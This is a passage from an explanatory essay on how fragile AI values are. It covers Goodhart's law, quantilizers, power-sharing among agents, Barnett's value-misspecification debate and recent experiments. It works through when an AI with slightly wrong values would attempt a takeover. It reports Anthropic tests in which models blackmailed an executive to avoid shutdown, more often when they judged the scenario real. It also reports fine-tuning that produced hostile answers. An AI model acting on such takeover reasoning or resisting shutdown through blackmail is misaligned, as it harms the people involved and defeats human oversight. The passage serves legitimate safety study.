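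Research on Goodhart's law has found a similar pattern. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the effect of strong optimisation depends critically on how common very large errors are compared with very high true values. As large errors become more common, further optimisation goes from helpful to useless, and then to harmful. Earlier proofs assumed that the errors were independent of the true goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and still finds a case in which large errors lead to too much optimisation. It also finds that when very large errors are rare enough, a link between error and goal doesn't change the basic result.

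A milder optimiser could avoid some of this danger. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. In the example with one mistake per million, a machine that picked at random from the top 1% of futures would get an average worth of about 0.995 and would choose a worthless one once in 10,000 attempts. These figures would stay the same however many futures it looked at.

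But a quantilizer can miss rare options that really are much better than the rest. If nearly all the possible value lies in one future in a billion, as some of the views Forethought calls "fussy" suggest, choosing from the top 1% will almost always miss it. Carlsmith raises the related doubt that pursuing the right goal less thoroughly seems to be just another way of doing worse.

Grace questions whether powerful machines will be extreme optimisers. No physical system can perfectly maximise a goal, and many useful systems don't come close. She imagines AIs that make plans to help Walmart earn money but never consider taking over the world to do so, because they behave like someone doing a job. Companies would have some reason to prefer such systems, because if relentless optimisers cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, they should also cause smaller problems that customers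 notice. But this only gives companies a reason to avoid harm their customers care about, and Grace expects them to build systems that are more agentic than is good for everyone else.

Many people also expect the danger to be smaller if power is divided among many agents with different values, even if none of them has quite the right ones. Carlsmith looked for a strong argument for this and didn't find one. Perhaps rivals would prevent each other from getting the last and strangest part of what they want, or agents that have to live together would produce something healthier than each would alone. But they might also bargain until they act like a single agent with a combined goal, or divide up the universe so that, for example, one fills its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with drawing pins.

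Suppose, in the earlier example, that a mind that wants only quality gets half the universe and a mind that wants only variety gets the other half. The first half would contain a single wonderful experience repeated endlessly, and the second would contain endlessly varied experiences with nothing good about them. The totals would be 0.5 of each, so by the formula √(xy) this universe would be as good as possible. Most people would probably think it lacked what matters, which suggests that quality and variety have to occur in the same lives. Dividing power helps only if it produces such lives.

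Fragility could also affect how machines behave before anyone controls the future. If their values differ slightly from ours, a future run by humans may be nearly worthless to them too. Suppose an AI values controlling the future at 1 and trying and failing at 0. If it values a human future at 0.9, it should try to seize control only when its chance of success is above 90%. If that value is 0.01, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Carlsmith notes that this matters less when taking over is easy and certain to work, because even an AI that would get 99% of what it wants from humans might take over for the remaining 1%.

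### Understanding values and acting on them

Language models provide some evidence about how hard it is for machines to learn what people value. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues should have become more optimistic after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Yudkowsky had illustrated the complexity of value with a literal-minded genie who is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does so by throwing her out. Soares had used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. GPT-4 instead generally does what people mean, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

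MIRI had described it as difficult to give a machine an explicit standard for telling good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett thought language models were close to solving this problem about as well as an ordinary person could, because anyone can ask them whether an outcome is good and read the answer. Developers could then use those answers to train other systems. This problem is separate from whether AIs would understand human values. Barnett did not accuse MIRI of believing they never would, since MIRI had said for years that a superintelligence would understand human values perfectly well and might not care about them.

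The usual reply is that most of the difficulty was always in getting a machine to pursue the right goal, since a model may know exactly what people want and use that knowledge for something else. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that the model has learned to behave ethically and applies this to new situations, as a person might. Others replied that MIRI used "human values" to mean what people would want after long reflection, which nobody can find out just by asking them or a model trained on their writing.

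Barnett has said that he was arguing about the complexity of value, not its fragility. He describes the original problem as finding a standard that a machine can safely maximise, and good answers to ordinary questions don't guarantee that. A model that scored futures by 0.51x + 0.49y would answer nearly every ordinary question correctly and still recommend a future with no variety. But someone could ask the model about that future directly before acting on the recommendation, and a model trained on human writing would probably identify what was wrong with it.

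Tests of models' choices suggest that they often get the weights wrong. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and worked out the values those choices implied. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. The model did value human life, but it weighed lives in a way that hardly anyone would defend. Forced choices between brief descriptions may be a poor guide to what a model would do with real power, but this still looks more like Grace's kind of error than a missing nose. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models differ in how much they like inventive tasks, and these also seem to be differences in weight.

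Other experiments support the reply that understanding is not enough. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in invented scenarios. In one, a model with access to a company's email found messages showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and some models wrote in their reasoning that this was unethical before they did it. Anthropic had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being shut down. When Opus 4 had to consider whether the scenario was a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it concluded the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

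Small changes in training can also have broad effects. In another 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The same flawed code had no such effect when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned a general attitude from the examples, so a narrow flaw in its training changed many of its values at once.
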